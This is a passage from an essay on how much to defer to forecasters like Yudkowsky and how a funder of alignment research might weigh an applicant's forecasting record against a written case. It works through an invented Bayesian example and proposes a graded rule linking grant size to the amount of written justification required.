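Some critics agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but they preferred to correct his probabilities for that rather than give more weight to cautious people who make few original claims. They also argued that deferring to someone on big questions is useful mainly for learning which ideas to take seriously, because there are far too many to examine. On this view, a person can be worth listening to even if his probabilities are poor. The other side replied that an unusually innovative thinker doesn't necessarily have probabilities that deserve extra weight, and that people need good probabilities as well.

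In his later reflections on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel wrote that in a second version he would either drop his overall claim about how much to defer or defend it more explicitly. This seems right. His examples are a hand-picked set of failures, and the Olympiad bet is a single success that came three years later. Nobody has a complete list of Yudkowsky's dated forecasts to show how often he was right, so neither side can appeal to a track record in the strict sense.

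The critics' point about ideas helps the alignment researcher, since a funder might reasonably back someone who finds neglected directions even if her probabilities are unreliable. But people could examine Yudkowsky's ideas only because he had written them down at great length, so the same defence doesn't apply to a researcher who can't explain her direction.

### A worked update

An invented example shows how much a strong record might change the funder's mind. Suppose he thinks there is a 20% chance that an applicant's choice of problem is good. Suppose also that 60% of people who choose well have a strong forecasting record, compared with 30% of people who choose badly. If the applicant has a strong record, the chance that her choice is good becomes

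(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.12 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 0.33.

So her choice is still twice as likely to be bad as good. If he has scored her forecasts and the record isn't strong, the chance that her choice is good falls to 0.08 ÷ 0.64, or 0.125.

He can add a written case to the same calculation. Suppose reviewers find the case convincing for 70% of good choices and 35% of bad ones, and people with strong records write no better than anyone else when their choices are equally good.

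| | No record yet | Strong record | Scored record, not strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading a case | 20% | 33% | 12.5% |
| After a convincing case | 33% | 50% | 22% |
| After an unconvincing case | 10% | 19% | 6% |

In this example the record and the written case are equally good evidence, and the funder learns most by using both. To see whether the written case is worth the effort, suppose a good project is worth four times the grant and a bad one is worth nothing, so he should fund any project with more than a 25% chance of being good. An applicant with a strong record has a 33.3% chance, so the funder could approve the grant without reading anything. His expected net gain would be 4 × 0.333 − 1, or 33 cents per dollar granted.

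If he reads a case first, he finds it convincing 47% of the time and then expects to gain a dollar per dollar granted. Otherwise he keeps his money. His expected gain is therefore 47 cents per dollar, about 13 cents more than before. If writing and reviewing a case costs $8,000, asking for one is worth the money only on grants above $60,000.

A strong record would make the written case unnecessary at any size only if the applicant's chance of choosing well stayed above 25% even after an unconvincing case. That chance would have to be 42% before he reads the case, so strong records would have to be about 2.9 times as common among people who choose well as among people who don't, rather than twice as common. Nobody has measured this ratio for research taste. If it were 1.1, a strong record would raise the chance only from 20% to about 22%.

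### A graded rule for the funder

A sensible rule would let a strong record shorten the written case, but by less for larger grants. A strong record should be complete and equivalent to at least 80 independent questions in the applicant's speciality, mostly about other people's projects. After the funder shrinks her lead to allow for luck, the applicant should still be ahead of both the base rate and a good language model. The amounts below are a starting point based on the invented example, and funders should adjust them to their own costs.

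| Size of grant | Strong record | No record yet | Scored record, not strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $60,000 | Half a page | Two pages | Full case |
| $60,000 to $250,000 | Two pages | Full case | Full case and outside review |
| Over $250,000 | Full case | Full case and outside review | Full case and outside review |

The half page should name the problem, describe the planned work, and state what result would make her stop. She can write this even if she can't explain why the direction feels promising. The two-page version should add how solving the problem would reduce the danger from AI and answer the best objection she knows of. It can leave out the pages applicants usually write to prove their competence. The funder might spend at most 10% of his budget on half-page grants, following the limit Karnofsky set for grants he couldn't see a case for.

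Some events should lead him to ask for a fuller case whatever the size of the grant:

- Her requests for the same direction add up to more than the next threshold. Otherwise she could split one large grant into several small ones.
- The first two experiments that she rated at 80% or higher both fail. If she were calibrated and the experiments were independent, this would happen at most 4% of the time.
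- The work moves to a kind of AI system that her record doesn't cover.
- Her peers' sealed forecasts differ from hers by 30 percentage points or more, or a reviewer identifies a specific flaw.
- The results could make AI more dangerous, or other teams plan to build on them.

Suppose the alignment researcher has a strong record and wants $300,000 for her two years. Under this rule, the funder could give her $50,000 for the first four months based on half a page of reasons. He would then need a full case before paying the other $250,000. By then she would have some results, which might make her reasons easier to state. If she still couldn't state them, he could pay a colleague who knows the field to question her for a day or two and help her write the case. If they couldn't write one together, he should hold back the rest until she had more results.
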